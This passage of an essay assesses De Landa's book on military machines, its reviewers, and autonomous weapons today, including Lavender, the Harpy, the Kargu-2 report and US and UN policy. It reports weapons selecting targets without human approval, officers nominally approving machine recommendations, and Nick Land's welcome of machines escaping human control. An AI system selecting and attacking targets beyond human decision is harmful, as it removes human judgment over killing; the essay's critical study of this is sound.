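The weakness of De Landa's alternative is that an interface can't give people time or authority. An officer with an excellent screen may still have only twenty seconds to decide, or a superior who expects agreement. A well-designed screen might even speed up approvals that ought to be slow.

### Warner's objections

Warner thought De Landa had underestimated how hard it is for machines to see. He wrote that computers could reason fairly well about a situation once somebody had described it to them, but could not reliably pick out what mattered on a battlefield. He therefore considered BRAVE more likely to succeed than PROWLER. He expected engineers to succeed by "narrowing the definition of success", since a robot that might never master a whole battlefield could still patrol a perimeter.

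This was a good prediction for the next twenty years, when radar-hunting drones went into service but robot infantry did not. De Landa had admitted that the breakthroughs were still to come, so the two men disagreed less about the technology than about how much to worry in advance. Since about 2012, neural networks have made machines far better at recognising vehicles and people in video. But the robotics professor Missy Cummings told 404 Media in *The Roboguard Revolution Is Short Circuiting* that AI systems do well in narrow circumstances and can perform "miserably" outside their training data. Recognising that a man is trying to surrender is also harder than recognising that he has a rifle.

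Warner objected on moral grounds that De Landa had ignored the lives robots could save by fighting in place of soldiers. The war in Iraq gave this objection some support. Singer counts no American ground robots in the original invasion force and about 12,000 by the end of 2008. Many helped to dispose of roadside bombs, which caused 40 percent of American deaths in Iraq.

But soldiers usually drove these robots by remote control. Their distance from the bomb protected them, and a robot can provide that distance without selecting its own targets. Autonomy adds protection only in narrower cases, such as when jamming cuts the radio link or missiles arrive too fast for a person to respond. Warner conceded that a country might go to war more recklessly if few of its own people would die. The book's alternative was high technology with people still making the decisions, so Warner was wrong to say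 that De Landa's only alternative to high-tech war was no war.

He also complained that "predatory" was deliberately sensational. Lundgren and Wood would probably agree, since they argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that a basic definition shouldn't prejudge the debate about the thing it defines, and "predatory" plainly does. The word does express one useful distinction, between weapons that wait for a victim, such as landmines, and weapons that search for one. De Landa would have had a stronger case if he had used it only for weapons that search.

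De Landa had quoted the zoologist Richard Dawkins on arms races between species. Warner ended by using Dawkins against him, suggesting that intelligent weapons might be just as inevitable as claws and armour. Governments can sometimes interrupt an arms race, however. Most countries gave up anti-personnel mines under a 1997 treaty. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they fear Russia, so the interruption may not last.

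### De Landa's own test

In November 2002 an American drone killed six suspected members of al-Qaeda in Yemen. The following year an interviewer asked De Landa whether the strike was a decisive step towards autonomous killing machines. He replied that the threshold he had warned about had not yet been crossed, and added, "The drone plane was being remotely guided, wasn't it?" The drone was remotely guided, and people selected the target and fired the missile.

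The same was true of SWORDS, which Singer calls the first armed robot designed to roam the battlefield. It could carry a machine gun or a rocket launcher, but a soldier controlled it by radio or through a fibre-optic cable.

De Landa's answer was right about Yemen, but the drone there was an odd test of his forecast. By then, Israel had for several years been selling the Harpy, a drone that hunts radars much as the BRAVE drones did. The book describes BRAVE 3000 as a first attempt at a predatory machine, and by that standard the Harpy was a finished one.

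### Weapons in 2025 and 2026

The usual term today is "autonomous weapon", which the Pentagon defines as a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood point out that some weapons have met this definition for decades, including missiles that home in on radars, systems that shoot down other missiles, and even landmines. The table shows how differently modern systems divide the work.

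| System | What selects the target? | What carries out the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a ship's gun against missiles, in automatic mode | The gun's computer | The gun |
| Harpy | The drone, from radars transmitting in its search area | The drone |
| Lavender, an Israeli targeting program | Officers, from the program's recommendations | Aircraft and other forces |
| Ukrainian drones with last-stage guidance | The operator | The drone, once the operator has marked the target |

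The Israeli military's Lavender program comes closest to the slide De Landa described. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published interviews with six intelligence officers, who said that early in the Gaza war the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, although the army knew that the program was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database, and said that analysts examined each target independently. If the officers are right, Lavender formally recommended targets but in practice came close to selecting them.

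Drones in the Ukraine war divide the work the other way round, with people selecting the targets and software taking over part of the attack. Jamming often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres, so some drones can now keep following a vehicle that the operator has marked on a screen. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to attack bombers at Russian air bases. Its security service said some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to complete their missions along routes planned in advance.

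The best-known report of a drone hunting people by itself comes from Libya. A United Nations panel wrote in 2021 that drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, had "hunted down" retreating soldiers the year before, and that the weapons could attack without a link to an operator. But the panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected a human target on its own, or that it had killed anyone.

Manufacturers' language can make this harder to judge. In December 2025 Boeing (2025) announced an "autonomous weapon engagement" in which its MQ-28, an uncrewed jet, shot down a target drone over South Australia. Two crewed aircraft took part, and the phrase doesn't make clear whether the MQ-28 or someone aboard one of them chose the target. It was also a test, and the organisers had put the drone there to be shot down.

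Bächle and Bareis conclude in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that weapons completely beyond human control are still largely hypothetical. This is compatible with Lundgren and Wood's long list of existing weapons, because a commander who launches a Harpy still chooses when and where it will search. De Landa's forecast has therefore come true for weapons that target radars and incoming missiles. The public evidence is much weaker for weapons that search for people and select them without approval.

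### American policy and the UN talks

The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include some supervised defences for ships and bases.

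Under this policy, a person can exercise judgement before the weapon has found anything, by deciding where it may search, for how long and for what kind of target. Whether the person is still in the loop depends on how tight those limits are. A drone has little left to decide if it may attack only radars in an empty stretch of desert for an hour, but nearly everything if it may attack "enemy fighters" in a city for a day.

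Governments have discussed limits on such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations in New York. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. In 2026 the Geneva group of experts agreed on a definition, which covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator stepping in, and cause deaths by doing so.

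Lundgren and Wood consider this definition too broad. A weapon that attacks only equipment may still kill people when debris falls on a town, so it could count as lethal even though nobody designed it to target people. The definition also restricts nothing by itself. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any member state, including those with the most advanced weapons, can block a rule based on it.

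## Who took up the book, and what did they make of it?

Warner mainly asked whether the weapons De Landa describes would work and whether they would be a bad thing. Several other early reviewers, who wrote for magazines about computers and popular culture, were more excited by his ideas about matter and machines.

Erik Davis opened his January 1992 review in the Voice Literary Supplement with Gulf War footage from a smart bomb as it dived into a roof. He admired De Landa's range and the way he explained Foucault and Deleuze without jargon, as if they were popular science. But he complained that the digressions sometimes resembled the chaos they described, and that the prose was "about as elegant as an instruction manual". Davis readily accepted the physics. He wrote that a turbulent stream doesn't look much like Napoleon's army, but "analogies stick" once you see both as dynamic systems.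 Many things can be compared in this way, though, and Davis didn't ask how anyone would find out if this analogy was wrong.

Branwyn called it the most fascinating and informative book he had read all year. He read it as both a warning about the military and a hopeful book about personal computers, which he thought the military had resisted because they undermined central control. Davis noticed that this hope offered little to anyone who wanted to shut down the military-industrial complex. People would have to free themselves from the machines by following the machines' lead, for example by building their own networks.

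Later coverage focused less on war. Davis's interview for Mondo 2000 lists psychedelic drugs among De Landa's influences, alongside Deleuze, Guattari and nonlinear science, and covers birdsong and bad drug trips far more than armies. Wired published *Out of Control* (1993), a conversation between the critic Mark Dery, De Landa and Mark Pauline, who staged battles between robots and remote-controlled weapons. De Landa told them that humans "didn't really invent machines", because a hurricane is already literally a motor.

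The hurricane is one of his better comparisons. A heat engine gets work out of heat as it flows from somewhere warm to somewhere cold, and the largest fraction it can turn into work is

(T₁ − T₂)/T₁,

where T₁ is the warmer temperature and T₂ the colder one, both in kelvin. With a sea at 300 kelvin and the top of the storm at 200, the limit is a third. Meteorologists use this reasoning to estimate how strong a hurricane's winds can become. Nobody has a similar calculation for an army.

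### Nick Land's review

Nick Land, who taught philosophy at Warwick, wrote a much more ambitious review for the journal Theory, Culture & Society in 1995. He called the book "a study in the limits of power". On his reading, an organisation that makes every decision at the top will eventually jam. If it has rivals, it must give its lower ranks more initiative or lose to organisations that do. Control therefore moves downwards without any need for a resistance movement, even if nobody at the top wants it to. When there is little competition, institutions tend to choose uniformity over efficiency.

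Much of this is in De Landa, who wrote that the rifle had forced armies to disperse control. But Land welcomes the process more wholeheartedly. He is pleased to find matter escaping human control and "carrying power up-river into meltdown". He dismisses De Landa's appeals for action as "occasional rallying cries", and treats the wish to get humans out of the loop as another symptom of the military's desire for control. He says little about the people the resulting weapons might kill.

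Land found the book repetitive, and "strangely enthralled" by the Cold War for something published in 1991. The second complaint is a little harsh, since the Soviet Union lasted until the end of that year. His criticism of De Landa's view of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme to build computers for artificial intelligence, was better founded. Land could not understand why such a severe critic of central planning was impressed by Japanese bureaucrats. He credited Japan's success to high savings and a disciplined government budget instead, and expected the project to waste a great deal of money. That was fairly easy to predict by 1995, because the project's main phase had ended in 1992 without producing the commercial machines its backers had hoped for.

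Land also thought De Landa treated science as too separate from business. The study of heat developed alongside the steam engine, and Land argued that a history that leaves out commerce makes social change look like a matter of political morality. This criticism seems fair for the passages on physics, but less so for the chapter on computers, where De Landa traces Air Force funding into factories.

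### Warwick and accelerationism

The last words of Land's review, "we haven't seen anything yet", echo a passage in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), which Deleuze and Guattari wrote before *A Thousand Plateaus*. There they ask whether revolutionaries should go further into the market rather than withdraw from it, and "accelerate the process". "Accelerationism" now refers to a family of views that grew out of this passage, and Land is its best-known figure. He believed that capitalism and technology would sweep away existing institutions, and perhaps humanity, and that nobody should try to slow them down.

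De Landa knew Land's circle. He spoke at all three Virtual Futures conferences at Warwick, from 1994 to 1996. *Cyber seers* (Durham, 1995) reports that 540 people attended the second, and that De Landa filled the main room late on a Friday evening, even after a techno party had started next door. He was one of the few speakers willing to criticise Deleuze and Guattari, for their obscure prose and poor grasp of geology. Land told Durham that many of the speakers at the first conference were people "we had been reading on courses", which suggests that Warwick's students had read De Landa too.

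The evidence of influence is clearer for De Landa's economics. In *Renegade Academia*, written in 1999, Reynolds (2009) lists De Landa's idea of "antimarkets" among the crucial influences on the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that formed at Warwick around Land and the cultural theorist Sadie Plant. De Landa took the idea from Braudel, who distinguished markets, where many small buyers and sellers meet and none controls the price, from big companies that can plan and manipulate prices. The group also liked De Landa's word "meshwork", for a network that grows without central control.

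De Landa developed these ideas mainly in essays and talks of the mid-1990s. Tyler lists a talk on markets and antimarkets at the 1996 conference. Plant and Land had already presented "Cyberpositive", their essay praising runaway markets, in 1992, and Plant told Reynolds that their position came from passages in Deleuze and Guattari. De Landa influenced the group, but accelerationism probably owes little to *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* in particular. The organisers of Virtual Futures also object that people have too often portrayed the conferences as festivals of accelerationism, when their purpose was "more sober and more urgent".

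De Landa and Land disagreed at the first conference. *Charles J. Stivale's Synopsis of VF 1994* (Stivale, 1994) describes the discussion after Land's closing talk, "Meltdown". De Landa used the word "strata" for anything that has hardened into a fixed structure, such as an institution or a habit. He said that *Anti-Oedipus* had preached breaking up the strata as fast as possible, but that *A Thousand Plateaus* was more careful, because strata broken up too quickly may fall back on people harder than ever. Land objected to De Landa's attributing intentions to Deleuze and Guattari, and even to the word "we". When someone later asked Land for an example of a tool that people could use now, he fell silent.

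De Landa had already taken this position in 1992, when he told Mondo 2000 that the key word was "caution", because near a singularity the smallest fluctuation can make things go wrong. Land believed much the same about singularities but drew the opposite conclusion. De Landa's advice follows more naturally from the science, if one cares what happens. When a small push may have huge and unpredictable effects, it is sensible to make small pushes and be ready to stop. But Land told the conference that he had little sympathy with the concept of responsibility.

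### Markets and militarism

Some critics thought the science itself was doing political harm. Judith Williamson, a cultural historian, told Reynolds that the Warwick group used chaos theory as a metaphor while denying that it was one, and that their "inevitabilism" left no room for human will. In 2003 an interviewer, Mallavarapu, asked De Landa whether people might use the idea of self-organising systems to justify, and even celebrate, militarism and free markets.

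De Landa replied that his view of markets gave less support to free-market politics than the traditional one. If markets settle at the best possible equilibrium, governments can only make things worse by interfering. But a self-organising market may go through booms and busts, which leaves "plenty of room for governments to intervene". He accepted the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that markets make good use of what individual buyers and sellers know, but denied that it applied to large corporations, which plan strategically and are in this respect more like armies. He therefore thought the theory could hardly justify globalisation, which was mostly the work of corporations.

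This is a good answer about markets. It shows that self-organisation doesn't have to produce good results, so pointing out that a market organises itself isn't enough to defend it. It doesn't show which interventions would help, and De Landa didn't think theory could. He preferred decentralisation because too much central control concentrates power, allows corruption and takes away people's skills, but he thought the right amount of decentralisation also had to be found by experiment.

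His answer about war is much weaker. He said the danger begins when central planners who do not fight make the decisions, and that the soldiers who do the killing and dying "are never as careless as that". "Never" is wrong, because American soldiers on the ground killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968. A helicopter crew intervened to save some of them, but this only shows that soldiers differ. De Landa's favourite example of decentralised command is the German army of the Second World War, and in 1992 he had himself remarked on how loosely organised Nazi tactics were and on the "smell of death" around them. Giving junior officers more freedom may make an army more effective, but it doesn't make its cause any better or its wars less frequent.

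### Bousquet's four machines

The political scientist Antoine Bousquet took up the history in De Landa's book rather than the politics. His doctoral thesis, *The Scientific Way of Warfare* (2007), which he later turned into a book, divides modern warfare into four periods, each with a dominant machine and a corresponding science. He writes that he started from a similar scheme by his supervisor, Christopher Coker, which had three machines: the clock, the steam engine and the computer. De Landa had taken his own three machines from the French philosopher Michel Serres. The table compares Bousquet's periods with De Landa's types.

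| Machine | Science | Bousquet's main military example | De Landa's nearest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Mechanics | Frederick the Great's drilled infantry | Clockwork army |
| Engine | Thermodynamics | Mass armies and industrial war | Motor army |
| Computer | Cybernetics, the study of control by feedback | American command in the Cold War and Vietnam | None |
| Network | Chaos and complexity theory | American "network-centric" warfare from the 1990s | Network army |

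Bousquet's extra period is useful because radios and computers can serve either centralized or decentralized command. A missile that corrects its course and a headquarters that keeps adjusting its orders both use feedback to stay on a path that someone has already chosen. De Landa described the failure of this approach in Vietnam, but his three types have no obvious place for an army with excellent communications and very little trust. Bousquet also puts the freedom of junior German officers in the age of the engine, whereas De Landa made it part of his first network army. An advantage of De Landa's arrangement is that it keeps radio and trust together, since the Blitzkrieg needed both.

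De Landa and Bousquet differ more deeply over how to use chaos theory. De Landa uses it to explain the whole history of warfare, including armies whose generals had never heard of it. Bousquet treats it as part of that history. He asks how soldiers borrowed ideas from the science of their day, and he readily calls the clock and the network metaphors. As a historian, he doesn't have to prove that an army works like a liquid, only that officers thought and organised as if it did. But this approach also means he can say less about why one kind of army beats another.

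De Landa expected the military to resist decentralised networks for a long time because they threatened central command, though Bousquet points out that De Landa could only speculate about this in 1991. American officers then enthusiastically took up the language of chaos and complexity, and the rapid invasion of Iraq in 2003 seemed at first to prove that the approach worked. The occupation went badly, and references to network-centric warfare soon disappeared from military doctrine. In the Swedish Defence University's *How scientific ideas are reflected in practices of war* (2022), Bousquet says that Western armies have pursued decentralisation for 20 to 30 years without achieving it. He suspects that they never will, because states are hierarchies. An army without a hierarchy might stop obeying the state, which few people would want.

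This is awkward for Land, who thought competition would force institutions to give up control. He could reply that Western armies have not yet faced strong enough rivals. But unless someone can measure competition independently of how armies are organised, he could say the same of any army that stayed centralised, so the theory would predict nothing.

### Swarms, Gaza and Ukraine

Some later writers have used De Landa's title more than his argument. Patrick Crogan's *Visions of Swarming Robots* (2019) mentions him once, as the writer who named the military's vision of "war in the age of intelligent machines". Crogan takes his own argument from the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who held that human intelligence depends on tools and records, and that people think reflectively only some of the time and otherwise act from habit. Crogan fears that an army which leaves combat to machines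 will lose the skills and experience that help soldiers decide who is a combatant and when not to shoot.

Crogan criticises *The Coming Swarm*, a 2014 report in which the defence analyst Paul Scharre recommended large groups of cheap robots that coordinate among themselves while people supervise the mission as a whole. Scharre warned that such robots might start "flash wars" faster than politicians could react, and wanted people to keep making the most critical decisions. Crogan asks how the supervisors would understand what was happening in time to make those decisions. He also notes that Scharre's animations of future battles show ships, missiles and tanks but no villages or farmers.

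Crogan doesn't apply any of this to De Landa, but the swarm is a serious problem for De Landa's argument. In his history, decentralising command usually means giving decisions to a sergeant or a tank commander, so it also keeps people in the loop. A swarm is decentralised too, since each robot responds to its neighbours and no central computer directs the group, but there may be no person involved in the decision to fire. An army could follow De Landa's advice about centralisation and still build the predatory machines he warned against.

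In April 2024, Davis reprinted his old review of the book in his newsletter. He called the book "visionary and foundational" and said it deserved reassessment because the wars in Gaza and Ukraine had made its subject more pressing. He admitted that outsiders could not know how far either war relied on AI. He feared that the world was sliding down a slope that, if De Landa was right, "non-linear, non-human forces" had already greased.

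Gaza is a good reason to reread De Landa on machines that go from advising to deciding, but a poor example of non-human forces. The officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine that same month also described human choices. They said the army approved the use of the program's lists early in the war and decided it could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a single junior militant.
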